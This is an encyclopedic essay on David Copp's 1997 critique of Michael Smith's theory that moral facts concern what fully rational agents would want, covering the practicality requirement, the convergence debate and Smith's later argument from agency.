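# David Copp's 1997 Critique of Michael Smith's Theory of Moral Facts

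## Smith's 1994 theory: moral facts as what fully rational agents would want

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, the Australian philosopher Michael Smith argues that moral facts are facts about what people would want done if they were fully rational. The book is a work of metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements mean and whether anything makes them true.

The moral philosopher David Copp, who had published a theory of his own in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), answered Smith in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, a long critique in the journal *Ethics*. Copp (1997) disputes two claims on which Smith's theory rests. One is that people have reason to do exactly what they would want to do if fully rational, which Copp argues is false. The other is that a person who believes she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or practically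 irrational. Copp argues that Smith's defence of that claim fails.

### The three claims

Smith's problem arises from three claims about moral judgement. Each is plausible when considered alone, and together they look inconsistent. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, repeats the original wording, which comes to this:

1. A judgement such as "it is right for me to keep this promise" expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
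2. Someone who makes such a judgement is, other things being equal, motivated to act on it.
3. People act only when they have a desire and a means-end belief (a belief about how to get what they desire), and the two are "distinct existences", David Hume's phrase for things that can each occur without the other.

"Objective" is meant in a strong sense here. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, quotes the book's explanation that only the circumstances of an act bear on whether it is right, so if two people act in the same way in the same circumstances, both act rightly or both act wrongly. The third claim is the Humean theory of motivation.

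Smith had spelled out the apparent contradiction five years before the book, in the opening paper of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*. According to the first claim, a moral judgement expresses a belief. According to the second, that belief has some necessary connection with motivation, and according to the third, motivation requires a desire. Together, these imply that a certain belief is necessarily connected with a certain desire. But the third claim also seems to rule out such a connection. Two travellers can agree that the train leaves at noon while only one of them wants to catch it, and it is hard to see why beliefs about what is right should be different.

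Most metaethical theories give up one of the three claims. A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgements express beliefs. Philippa Foot, writing in 1972, accepted that they do but denied that they are necessarily linked to motivation, a position known as externalism. John McDowell rejected the Humean theory. Smith aimed to keep all three by finding an account of what moral beliefs are about that would explain why a rational person acts on them.

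### Two kinds of reason

Smith's solution starts from an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is the desire and means-end belief that together explain why someone acted. A normative reason is a consideration that justifies an action, whether or not it moves anyone. Schueler (1996), in *How Can Reason Be Practical?*, quotes Smith's example of writing the book itself. Smith's motivating reason for typing is his desire to write a book, together with his belief that he can do so by typing these words. His normative reason, as he sees it, is that it would be desirable to write a book and that typing these words is a way to do it.

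An action can be explained without being justified. Schueler describes a man called Ralph who goes to the bank to buy coffee because he mistakenly believes that banks sell it. Ralph's desire and false belief explain the trip, but there may be no good reason for him to make it.

Smith accepts Hume's view of motivating reasons but rejects the corresponding view of normative ones. He holds that whether an action is justified depends on what the agent would want if she were fully rational, not simply on what she happens to want.

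### Full rationality

Smith treats this link between normative reasons and rational desire as a platitude, a truth that anyone who has the concept of a reason implicitly accepts. To define full rationality, he borrows from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who had tied a person's reasons to what she would be motivated to do after deliberating soundly from her existing motives. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith finds three conditions in Williams: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.

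Williams's best-known example shows why the first two matter. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. He may be perfectly sensible given his evidence, but he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Full rationality therefore demands much more than making good use of the information one has.

For Williams, correct deliberation involves more than choosing effective means. It includes vividly imagining an outcome, which can create or destroy a desire. It also includes making a vague aim specific, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening decides what would make it entertaining.

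Smith adds that the fully rational agent is free of depression, apathy and similar conditions that weaken the will, and that she tries to make her desires as a whole coherent and justified. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, identifies the second requirement, that desires be systematically justifiable, as the source of Smith's disagreement with Williams about whether reasons are relative to the person who has them.

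Smith models this part of deliberation on reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. He thinks we can adjust desires in the same way. In an invented example, a woman wants to help each of three friends through an illness but is indifferent to a fourth friend in the same position. A general desire that her friends get help when they are ill would unify and make sense of the first three desires. It would also make her indifference to the fourth friend look odd. If she acquires the general desire and loses the indifference, her desires form a more unified set than before. A fully rational agent has carried this process as far as it can go.

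None of these conditions specifies what the agent must want. As Sobel points out, Smith could have guaranteed agreement among rational agents by counting as rational only those who reach certain approved conclusions. Instead, he described a procedure and left its results open.

### Advisor or exemplar

There are two ways to get from the desires of a fully rational person to the reasons of an ordinary one:

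- On the exemplar model, you have a normative reason to do what your fully rational self would do in your situation.
- On the advisor model, you have a normative reason to do what your fully rational self would want you, as you actually are, to do in your situation.

Smith adopts the advisor model, which he defends in *Internal Reasons* (1995) with the case of a player who has just lost humiliatingly at squash. If the player were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he badly wants to hit the winner in the face with his racket, and he probably would if he went over to shake hands. His fully rational self would therefore want him to leave the court.

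The arithmetic is easier to see in a later case from Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), about someone who desires only as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over the long run. She can eat an apple or a chocolate, and the apple would serve her better in the long run. But the chocolate is right in front of her, and she irrationally wants it more. She could overcome the temptation by exercising self-control, which is painful for her.

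Smith gives no figures, so the following are purely illustrative. Let the apple be worth 10 units of pleasure and the chocolate 6, and let the self-control that she needs to choose the apple cost 5. Her fully rational self feels no temptation and pays no such cost, so she compares 10 with 6 and eats the apple. On the exemplar model, the actual woman therefore has most reason to eat the apple too. But an advisor who shares her concern for long-run pleasure has to count what the choice would cost her:

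- Apple: 10 − 5 = 5
- Chocolate: 6

The advisor wants her to eat the chocolate, so on the advisor model that is what she has most normative reason to do. If the need for self-control had reduced the apple's value by only 3, the apple would have been worth 7 and the two models would have given the same result. With these values, the advisor favours the apple whenever the reduction is less than 4.

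### Convergence

So far the analysis allows people to have quite different reasons, depending on the desires they had when they began deliberating. Williams accepted this, but Smith holds that the concept of a normative reason requires convergence, meaning that all possible fully rational agents would have the same desires about what is to be done in given circumstances.

Sobel finds two main arguments for this in the book. The first is that when two people dispute whether there is a reason to do something, they think they are disagreeing about the same thing. If reasons were relative, Smith thinks, each would typically mean "reason for me", and they could talk past each other. The second is that a person's starting desires are an accident of who she is. Smith writes, in a passage quoted by Strandberg, that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". Desires that every rational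 agent would share are not arbitrary in this way.

Smith's convergence concerns what each agent would want for herself if she were in the circumstances in question. This differs from everyone wanting the same state of the world. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we agree about who should get it, but we want different things for ourselves.

This leaves room for differences of taste, because Smith counts a person's tastes among her circumstances. Smith prefers beer to wine, so he has a reason to go where the beer is good. He can agree that if he preferred wine, the excellent wine at the local bar would give him a reason to go there. Two rational people can therefore order different drinks while agreeing completely about what anyone with a given taste has reason to order.

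The word "possible" in the definition matters because Smith needs agreement among all the fully rational agents there could be. He asks us to imagine that everyone who actually exists wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be accidental. In another possible world people might all want something else, and the moral facts there would be different. Even complete agreement among actual people would thus leave morality relative to the desires they happen to have.

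### From reasons to rightness

Smith distinguishes moral reasons from other normative reasons, such as a reason to choose beer, by their content. On his account, an act is right in given circumstances if and only if it is of the appropriate moral kind and we would want ourselves to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational.

The theory leaves that kind loosely defined. Smith had in mind desires that people flourish, or that they receive equal concern and respect, in some sense of those words. He meant the description to be vague enough for utilitarians and their opponents alike to accept. (In 1994 he used "right" for what is obligatory. He later came to think that it is better understood as "permissible".)

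Smith's analysis supports his first claim because it holds that moral judgements express beliefs about what all fully rational agents would want done, and these beliefs are true or false regardless of what the person judging wants. The analysis also commits him to moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements give every agent reasons that do not depend on that agent's actual desires.

### The practicality requirement

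The second claim must be revised before it can follow from the analysis, because people who are depressed, exhausted or weak-willed sometimes judge an act right but feel no inclination to do it. Smith therefore replaces "other things being equal" with a more definite condition. The final version of the practicality requirement is that someone who judges it right for her to act in a certain way in certain circumstances is either motivated to act that way in those circumstances or practically irrational.

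The requirement allows other desires to outweigh the motivation, so a rational person can judge that she ought to stay and help, have some motivation to do so, and still leave. She can also satisfy the requirement by giving up a moral belief instead of acquiring a desire to match it.

Smith has separate arguments for the requirement, which come up with Copp's objections. The analysis of rightness also leads to it directly:

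1. A woman judges that it is right for her to visit a sick neighbour.
2. Rightness entails a normative reason, so in judging this she believes that she has a normative reason to make the visit.
3. To believe that, on Smith's analysis, is to believe that her fully rational self would want her to make it.
4. If she has no desire at all to go, she lacks a desire that she herself believes she would have for her actual situation if her desires were fully informed and coherent. Her belief and her desires do not fit together, and this misfit is a form of practical irrationality.

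The argument depends mostly on its last step. Smith supports this step by comparing two people who both believe that they would want to do something if their desires were maximally informed, coherent and unified. One wants to do it and the other doesn't. Smith thinks it obvious that the first has the more coherent psychology, and he thinks this holds even if her belief about her fully rational self is false.

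Smith can keep the Humean theory of motivation because he treats the belief that one has a reason to act and the desire to act as separate states. A depressed person can have the belief without the desire. Smith holds only that such a person necessarily falls short of rationality. If a rational person believes she has a reason to visit her neighbour, that belief will cause a desire to visit, unless she already has one. The desire combines with a means-end belief, such as the belief that the number 12 bus goes past the neighbour's house, to produce the action. All action still comes from desire, as Hume held, but deliberation about reasons can create new desires.

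### If rational agents would not converge

The account so far covers what moral judgements mean. It does not show that any act is right, just as a definition of "unicorn" does not show that unicorns exist. In Smith's theory, whether any act is right depends on whether fully rational agents really would converge in what they want.

If fully rational agents would not converge in what they want, Smith holds that there are no normative reasons, whether moral or ordinary practical ones, because convergence is part of the concept of a normative reason. An act can be right only if there is a normative reason to do it, so there would be no moral facts either, and every judgement that some act is right would be false.

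That is the error theory, the view of the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie that moral judgements are sincere attempts to state facts but that no such facts exist. Smith and Mackie largely agree about what such judgements claim. Both think that they ascribe reasons that bind people whatever they want, but they disagree about whether any such reasons exist. In the 1989 paper Smith had mentioned another possible response to failure, to revise the concept of rightness and settle for a relativistic one.

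The book ends optimistically, with Smith proposing to assume that rational agents would converge and to look for the arguments that would prove it. By 2024, however, he had concluded that the book's own argument for convergence failed.

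## Copp's two objections of 1997 and Smith's replies

Copp's article appeared in *Ethics* alongside critiques of Smith's book by David Brink and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, and Smith answered all three in the same issue. Smith (2004), in *In Defence of The Moral Problem*, a reprint of that answer, concedes that the book would have been clearer and more convincing if he had read his critics before writing it. He lists four main complaints on which they more or less agree:

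- The argument for the practicality requirement needs more spelling out.
- The account of the fully rational agent needs more justification.
- Smith needs a better defence of his claim about what our beliefs about reasons and rightness are beliefs about.
- He also needs to explain more clearly how such beliefs can rationally produce desires.

### Reasons and rational desire

Copp first objects to Smith's claim that people's reasons match the desires they would have if fully rational. Copp calls this assumption familiar and argues that it is false. If he is right, Smith's theory no longer links rationality to rightness. Even if every possible fully rational advisor wanted you to do something, it would still be an open question whether you had a reason to do it.

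The objection therefore doesn't depend on whether rational agents would converge. Convergence is not one of the two targets Copp names in his abstract, and it is not in Smith's list of complaints either.

In his reply, Smith insisted that reasons cannot be relative to the desires people happen to have, and remarked that arbitrariness undermines normativity. In the same passage, which Strandberg quotes, he called it incoherent to suppose that merely happening to have certain desires could constitute a fact about rational justification. This responds to people who would base reasons on actual desires, but it doesn't help against a critic who doubts that reasons depend on desires at all, even idealised ones.

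Strandberg thinks the advisor model gives the wrong result in a modified version of the squash example. In his version, the losing player is able to shake the winner's hand without hitting him, but he badly wants to hit him and very probably will if he walks over. A fully rational advisor who knew the odds would want him to leave the court. Strandberg thinks it would be more desirable for him to go over and shake hands, because he can do so and only his own desire stands in the way, and we don't usually accept a nasty desire as an excuse.

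The case is not decisive. A friend watching the match would probably also tell the player to leave, and Smith can say that good advice takes a person's likely failings into account. But the player then has a reason to leave only because he is likely to behave badly, and it is natural to think he has a better reason to control himself.

Smith has another argument for the advisor model. If you believe only that your fully rational self would act in a certain way in her own circumstances, that need not affect what you want in yours. But if you believe that she would want you, as you are, to act that way, her advice is about your own circumstances, and by ignoring it you show that you cannot take good advice. Strandberg suspects that this argument is circular. Smith uses his account of reasons to show that anyone who believes she has a reason to act will, if rational, want to act, so he can't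 then use that conclusion to support the account.

On the complaint that full rationality itself needs more justification, Smith explained in 2024 why he had thought that reason could require people to make their desires more general, coherent and unified. He was influenced by non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes but also accept that we should revise our moral principles in the same way. If the principles express desires, the desires must be open to the same criticism. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that desires are beyond criticism, but it doesn't show that people have reason to do whatever they would want after such criticism, which is the claim that Copp rejects.

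Smith has partly conceded the objection about the content of our beliefs. In the book he held that rival theorists were wrong about the concepts they themselves used in moral judgements. By 2024 he no longer thought he had to accuse them of this error, because ordinary moral thinking might be more varied than he had imagined. He now argues that moral concepts, as he understands them, are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world. Some people may therefore make moral judgements without believing anything about what they would want if fully rational.

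### The argument from changes of mind

Copp's second objection is that Smith's defence of the practicality requirement fails. Smith's main argument for the requirement in the book concerns people who change their minds. Millar (2005), in *Making Moral Judgements*, recounts the example of a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend convinces her that the libertarians' fundamental values are mistaken and that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now be motivated to vote for them. Smith thinks any theory of moral judgement must explain why motivation follows judgement so reliably in people like her.

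The practicality requirement gives a simple explanation. The voter has come to believe that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and she is not practically irrational, so she is motivated to do it. Externalists think that a rational person can make the judgement and remain unmoved, so they need to find a desire that accounts for the change. Smith considers two:

- She might want to do the particular thing that she believes to be right. But before the conversation, this was a desire to vote for the libertarians. If externalism is true, she could keep that desire after changing her judgement, so it does not explain the change. Philosophers call this a desire *de re*.
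- She might have a standing desire to do what is right as such, whatever that turns out to be. This does explain the change, since her new belief tells her how to satisfy the old desire. Philosophers call this a desire *de dicto*.

Smith argues that the desire to do what is right as such is the only one that could help externalists, and that it gives an unattractive picture of good people. He thinks something is wrong with a man who can save either his wife or a stranger and saves his wife only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right. According to Smith, good people care directly about their families and friends, and about things like honesty and justice. In a passage quoted by Strandberg (2007) in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, he calls caring only about doing what is right "a fetish or moral vice".

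According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), one of Copp's several challenges to the argument is a serious doubt that moral motivation is as regular and reliable as people commonly suppose. If it isn't, there is less for either side to explain. The doubt is hard to test against Smith's claim because Smith speaks only of good and strong-willed people and can attribute any exception to a weak will.

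Copp also sees nothing fetishistic in supposing that a good person is disposed to do the right thing. In any case, he thinks externalists have another explanation, which is that a person might be disposed to form an immediate desire to do whatever she believes to be right or judges to be valuable. In the voter's case, the new belief would trigger a new desire to vote for the social democrats, and she would not want this merely as a means of doing right. The disposition would be part of her character, and an externalist can add that a rational person might lack it.

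This seems to me the most effective of Copp's replies, since the disposition is neither of the desires that Smith considers. A related proposal by James Dreier appeals to a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* argues that Dreier's proposal turns out to be a form of internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. A rational agent with this second-order desire will be disposed towards coherence, and so will have some motivation to act on her moral judgements. A mere disposition to form desires does not obviously have this consequence, because a person who lacks it need not have conflicting desires.

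### In defence of wanting to do right

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, defends the desire to do what is right as such. He points out that the man who saves his wife has not changed his mind, so the example tells us nothing about people who have. Suppose instead that someone has always thought morality was undemanding and comes to believe that it requires him to give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. If at first only a general desire to do right moves him to make the sacrifice, it would be strange to call him a fetishist.

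Lillehammer's other cases concern people who have not changed their values. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but for the moment she doesn't care about them. Her standing desire to do what is right stops her. A father discovers that his son is a murderer and judges it right to go to the police, knowing that the son will be executed. Lillehammer thinks a good father need not have a direct desire to send his son to his death.

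These cases show that a desire to do right can be a useful safeguard in a person who also cares directly about other things. Smith's charge is aimed at someone whose only basic moral motive is that desire. Externalists can answer it simply by saying that good people have both kinds of motive, and Lillehammer points out that externalism allows them to say this.

Strandberg's 2007 paper reduces the role of the general desire further. He imagines a woman who refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges it right to give and wants to do so. Her desire to help people in need explains both her earlier refusal and her later generosity, since she had that desire all along and only her belief about how to help has changed.

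Smith's voter is a harder case because her fundamental values change. Strandberg notes that Smith refers to such cases in his 1997 reply. He suggests that people who adopt new values often already have some desire that fits those values. For example, an egoist who becomes an altruist has probably felt an inclination to help others before. Strandberg admits that this won't cover everyone. For the remaining cases, externalists can appeal to a desire to do right as such, or to a disposition like the one Copp describes.

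Lillehammer also proposes replacing the practicality requirement with a weaker principle, that someone who judges an act right and has a normative reason to do it will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. This allows a rational person to be unmoved by a terrible moral judgement. Someone might come to believe that morality requires drowning disabled babies at birth, and Lillehammer denies that he would be irrational if he felt no motivation to do it. Smith can partly answer this, because his requirement can also be met by giving up the belief. He had already withdrawn the claim that people always have a normative reason to act on their judgements about what is rational, and said only that they "rationally should" do so. Lillehammer replies that he does not understand the force of this "should".

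### Is the requirement a tautology?

Copp had raised a different worry in *Moral Obligation and Moral Motivation* (1995), two years before his *Ethics* article. He describes a woman, Alice, whom Smith would call weak-willed and therefore irrational. Copp thinks she may be rational in every respect. If Smith calls her irrational merely because she isn't motivated to do what she thinks she ought to do, then the practicality requirement is just the tautology that people who make moral judgements are motivated by them except when they aren't.

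Copp also argues that Smith's good and strong-willed person must be free of every relevant kind of irrationality. Otherwise depression might keep her from being moved by a new judgement, and the requirement would not explain why her motivation is reliable.

In his 1997 reply, Smith instead discusses the "moralist", someone who is motivated to do what she judges right, at least if she is not practically irrational. He explains the moralist's reliability by analysing moral judgements as beliefs about normative reasons. Millar objects that this description of the facts comes too close to assuming what Smith needs to prove. A neutral description would be that most people are motivated by their moral judgements most of the time. Externalists can explain this by supposing that what morality requires usually coincides with what people have reason to do.

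Smith's best response to the charge of tautology is to find something wrong with the unmoved person besides her lack of motivation. His argument from coherence is meant to do this.

### The amoralist and the argument from coherence

An amoralist sincerely makes moral judgements, is not moved by them, and seems otherwise rational. Millar quotes the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. Patrick agrees that he has an obligation to help, but can't be bothered and shows no regret afterwards. If Patrick is possible and is not irrational, the practicality requirement is false.

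In the book Smith replies that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail. He compares them to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably through another sense. We might hesitate to say that this person really makes colour judgements. Similarly, Smith thinks that someone who is never moved by moral judgements has not fully mastered moral words.

Millar thinks the comparison with colour doesn't help Smith, who accepts that a depressed person can make a genuine moral judgement without being motivated by it. The parallel claim about colour would have to allow genuine colour judgements without the visual experience, and people do make these. For example, a man whose partner tells him over the phone that she has painted the bathroom green can then tell a friend that it is green. Copp's more basic criticism, in his 1995 paper, is that Smith's reply to the amoralist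 relies on the practicality requirement and so cannot be used to defend it.

The argument from coherence does not have this problem. It rests on Smith's comparison of two people who share a belief about what they would want if fully rational, only one of whom has the matching desire. Suppose Patrick believes his fully rational self would want him to help the stranger, but he has no desire to help. He lacks a desire he thinks he would have if his desires were in better order, and Smith can call this a fault without mentioning morality.

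If Patrick does not have this belief, the argument does not apply to him. According to Smith's analysis, he then doesn't really believe that it is right to help. Externalists reject the analysis and will say that he still believes it is right.

There are difficulties even if Patrick has the belief. Smith's account of full rationality requires coherence among desires, but Patrick's mismatch is between a belief and his desires. Strandberg doubts that beliefs and desires can cohere, because on Smith's own view beliefs are meant to fit the world and desires are meant to make the world fit them. Sayre-McCord had raised a similar question in 1997, and Strandberg finds that Smith's reply dealt more with coherence among desires.

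Strandberg also points out that the two kinds of coherence can conflict. A woman might wrongly believe that her fully rational self would want her to stop speaking to her brother. If she acquires that desire, she becomes more rational in one way, because her desires match her belief better, but less rational in another, because she would not have this desire if her desires were fully coherent.

In *Has Smith Solved the Moral Problem?*, Breckenridge and Cohen (2019) find that the argument works only with two further assumptions, that the agent knows what she desires and that she believes she is rational. They conclude that if Smith has solved the moral problem, he has solved it only for people who meet both conditions.

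It is easy to see why these assumptions matter if we write down what Patrick might think:

1. If I were rational, I would want to help.
2. I am rational.
3. I do not want to help.

These three statements cannot all be true, so if Patrick believes all three, his beliefs contradict each other. But he may be mistaken about his own desires and not believe the third. He may also reject the second and conclude that he is not fully rational. In either case, his beliefs are consistent.

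Patrick can plausibly reject the second statement, since hardly anyone could sensibly claim to be fully rational in Smith's sense, which rules out every false belief. Smith can still say that Patrick has admitted to falling short of the ideal. But everyone falls short of it, so Smith needs to show that Patrick's indifference is a more serious fault.

### What Copp accepts

Copp still believes that there are moral facts. His 1995 book defends a form of moral realism on which moral judgements express beliefs, some of which are true. But he does not think that externalists can treat moral beliefs like any other beliefs. In *Moral realism*, Copp (1991) had criticised Brink, a fellow externalist, for being unable to explain the normativity of moral judgement.

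In *Moral Obligation and Moral Motivation* Copp rejects the more interesting forms of internalism, but he thinks they are attempts to capture something true, which is that moral judgements are relevant to choice because of their content. He explains this by appeal to moral standards and what would justify them. If morality requires Patrick to help the stranger, the requirement is relevant to what Patrick should do, and he can't escape it by saying that such things don't motivate him. Copp thinks this counts against internalism, since the requirement applies whether or not Patrick is motivated.

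Copp also allows for a necessary link with motivation. Millar reports that Copp distinguishes moral belief from moral conviction, a more complex state that does entail being motivated. Patrick could therefore believe that he ought to help without being convinced of it in this sense. Millar adds that Copp was more sympathetic to internalism in a later article.

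## Would fully rational agents want the same things? The dispute from 1996 to 2024

Many of Smith's other critics focused on the claim that all fully rational agents would want the same things. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons were among the earliest, with *Troubles for Michael Smith's Metaethical Rationalism* (1996). Smith has since replaced the book's argument for convergence with a new one.

### Why actual agreement is not enough

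Critics disagreed about whether Smith meant contingent convergence, an agreement that happens to hold among the agents who actually exist, or necessary convergence, which would hold among all possible fully rational agents.

Smith's theory requires that fully rational agents necessarily converge in their desires, as his imagined world of pleasure-seekers shows. If a stranger who wanted only knowledge arrived there, and her desires were as coherent and well informed as the pleasure-seekers' own, they could not show that she was mistaken. They could restore agreement by killing her, but Sobel remarks that killing dissenters can't make us right.

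If the desires of fully rational agents necessarily converge, something about rational deliberation must explain why, and Smith accepts that the obvious candidates don't. The lover of pleasure and the lover of knowledge can both have general and unified desires. More information won't make their desires converge either, because the information Smith requires is about means to ends.

The book's explanation relied on the claim that when argument changes a rational person's beliefs about what is desirable, her desires change to match. Ideal reasoners who ended up with the same beliefs about desirability would therefore have the same desires. Smith still had to show that argument would lead them to the same beliefs.

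### The evidence from past agreement

Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes Smith as saying that the best explanation is that people are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", which are truths we can know by reflection alone. We might make a similar inference about physics, that growing agreement is best explained by there being facts to discover.

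Smith adds that we tend to overlook how much people already agree on. Argument has helped to settle disputes that once looked hopeless, such as those over workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. He thinks the disputes that continue are often due to poor reasoning.

Sobel replies that past agreement had other causes. People have often won moral arguments with bad logic or false information. Some were simply persuasive, and sometimes their listeners were in no position to object or already shared their upbringing and moral vocabulary.

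Hassan illustrates this with experiments. In one, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. In another, from 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. They saw very different movements, but their judgements converged when they had to describe what they saw to the group. Both experiments suggest that people can come to agree without hearing a better reason, though neither involved moral argument.

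To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which sound, well-informed arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel points out that Smith makes such cases harder to find by endorsing Derek Parfit's suggestion that religious belief held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is still very young. If so, much past agreement depended on religious authority, and Smith can't use it as evidence of what reason would achieve.

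Even if the human record is good, it is weak evidence about every possible rational agent. Human beings share a biology and a long childhood among other people, and these may explain why they can persuade one another.

### Tastes, ideals and pain

Sobel also argues that rational agents would have to agree about much more than morality. He admires how Smith counts tastes among a person's circumstances, but he doesn't think this works for ideals. He takes the distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, which makes his dislike a taste. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be.

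Smith's full convergence requires rational agents to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and to share the same ideals. But some ideals are purely personal. A man might want to dress fashionably even if he stopped caring about his looks, without thinking that badly dressed people are immoral or irrational. It is hard to see why becoming fully rational would make him lose this ideal or make everyone else adopt it.

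Sobel's strongest objection is to the book's claim that nobody has any normative reasons if convergence fails. A woman with her hand on a hot stove would then have no reason to move it, because some possible rational being wants different things. Smith could retreat to the view that a reason exists wherever all rational agents share the relevant desire, even if they disagree about other things. This might preserve the reason to avoid pain, but Sobel would still object that simply liking chocolate ice cream better than vanilla gives him a reason to choose it.

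Sobel also does not accept that people would talk past each other if reasons were relative. If two friends argue about whether Anna has reason to change jobs, on Williams's view they are arguing about what Anna would want after sound deliberation, and one of them may be wrong.

Rational agents who agree completely might still come into conflict. In the book, Smith describes someone who can save either his own drowning child or two strangers, and he allows that "my child" can be a reason to save the one. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that rational agents all want the same outcomes. He suggests that they instead share an aim of the form "save my own child". Two rational parents could share that aim completely and still fight over the only lifebelt because each wants it for their own child.

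### The Daleks

In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman (1999) tests the convergence claim against the Daleks, aliens from the television series *Doctor Who*. Daleks care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who isn't a Dalek. They are brilliant logicians and pursue these ends with great ingenuity. Lenman sees no reason to expect that any amount of rational argument would lead them to share our view of what is right.

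Smith can reply that full rationality also requires coherent and unified desires. Lenman answers with a dilemma. If rationality requires little more than consistency, it is unlikely to rule out what Daleks want. If it requires much more, it probably already has moral content, and calling the Daleks irrational is just another way of calling them bad. Smith's requirement of coherence doesn't obviously escape the dilemma, because a desire to exterminate everyone else is very general and a Dalek could organise its whole life around it.

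Lenman also denies that values lose their force if other rational beings could lack them. He gives the example of Romeo, who has no reason to love Juliet rather than another girl, or to like girls at all. If you convinced Romeo of this, he would love her no less, and that would be sensible. We might likewise care about justice because of how we were brought up and still take it seriously. We can also disagree with Daleks about what should happen without expecting reason to settle it, just as people disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock.

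Lenman asks how we know, even if Smith is right that there is an argument every rational being would accept, that it wouldn't support the Daleks, the aliens in Doctor Who who try to exterminate other species. He thinks that if reason turned out to require extermination, we would stop caring what reason requires, which suggests that our moral commitments don't now depend on what it requires.

Smith has a partial answer. He ties rightness to people's flourishing or equal respect, so extermination could not turn out to be right. But his theory would still imply that we had a normative reason to exterminate people, an implication Lenman finds unacceptable.

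### Shinger and Shcanlon

The objection that persuaded Smith comes from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Reflective equilibrium can only be as good as the judgements that go into it. Two people who start from different judgements may both reason carefully and still reach different conclusions.

Smith illustrates the problem with two invented philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Their desires differ because Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants to produce the best overall results, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another.

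Convergence holds only if at least one of them falls short of being an ideal reasoner. On Smith's theory, the truth about what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. If we picked out the ideal reasoner as the one whose premises lead to that truth, we would have to know what ideal reasoners agree on before we could identify them.

In the book, Smith tried to exclude bad reasoners by accusing them of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not recognise these faults without already assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. For example, Shinger might refuse to give way to Shcanlon because he is arrogant, but he might also be right.

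In 2024 Smith called the book's attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure". He added that if we had only the book's arguments, we would have grounds to think moral rationalism false. He also said he was not surprised that some readers had become error theorists.

### Smith's argument from agency

Smith's new argument doesn't start from anyone's moral beliefs. It starts from what it is to be an agent, a strategy known as constitutivism.

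The first step is that agents can be better or worse as agents. Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a kind of thing "goodness-fixing" if you can know what a good one would be like from knowing what the kind is. A good toaster, for example, makes good toast. Goodness of this sort need not be moral, since a good parasite feeds well at its host's expense. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, and some do this better than others. Sharks and magpies are agents too, but they rank below adult humans as agents because they can't think about reasons.

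Smith ranks highest the ideal agents, who reliably do what they have most normative reason to do. They don't do this by luck, and they would still do it in different circumstances.

Smith uses this idea to compare theories about what reasons people have. Other things being equal, he prefers a theory that assumes less about the world. He also prefers one on which ideal agents would act on their reasons more reliably.

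He then considers a Humean theory on which each person's reasons depend on her own desires, once they are coherent and she knows how to satisfy them. He also gives the ideal agent self-control. For example, she might pinch herself whenever she is about to act against her judgement, if the pain brings her desires back into line with it.

Such an agent's present desires may still lead her to damage her own future. A student who cares only about tonight's party might take a drug that ruins the memory she will need when she later wants to become a doctor. Other people may also get in the agent's way. The Humean can assume that their desires fit with hers, that she can dominate them, or that they are too far away to matter, but the agent's success then depends on that condition.

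Smith's solution is to make two desires part of what it is to be ideal:

- **To help:** the agent wants everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and to realise their desires.
- **Not to interfere:** she wants not to obstruct anyone's use of those capacities, unless they are using them to obstruct others.

Smith also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one lost the desire not to interfere, she would still believe she had reason to hold back, and her self-control would make her do so. He concludes that ideal agents act on their reasons more reliably on this theory than on the Humean one.

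If the argument works, it establishes a limited form of necessary convergence. All possible ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, and Smith takes these shared desires to be the source of moral reasons. They may differ in everything else, so they need not share the fashion-conscious man's ideal or Sobel's preference for chocolate ice cream. Smith now says that he was wrong to require convergence for non-moral reasons, which deals with much of Sobel's criticism.

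### Bukoski's criticism

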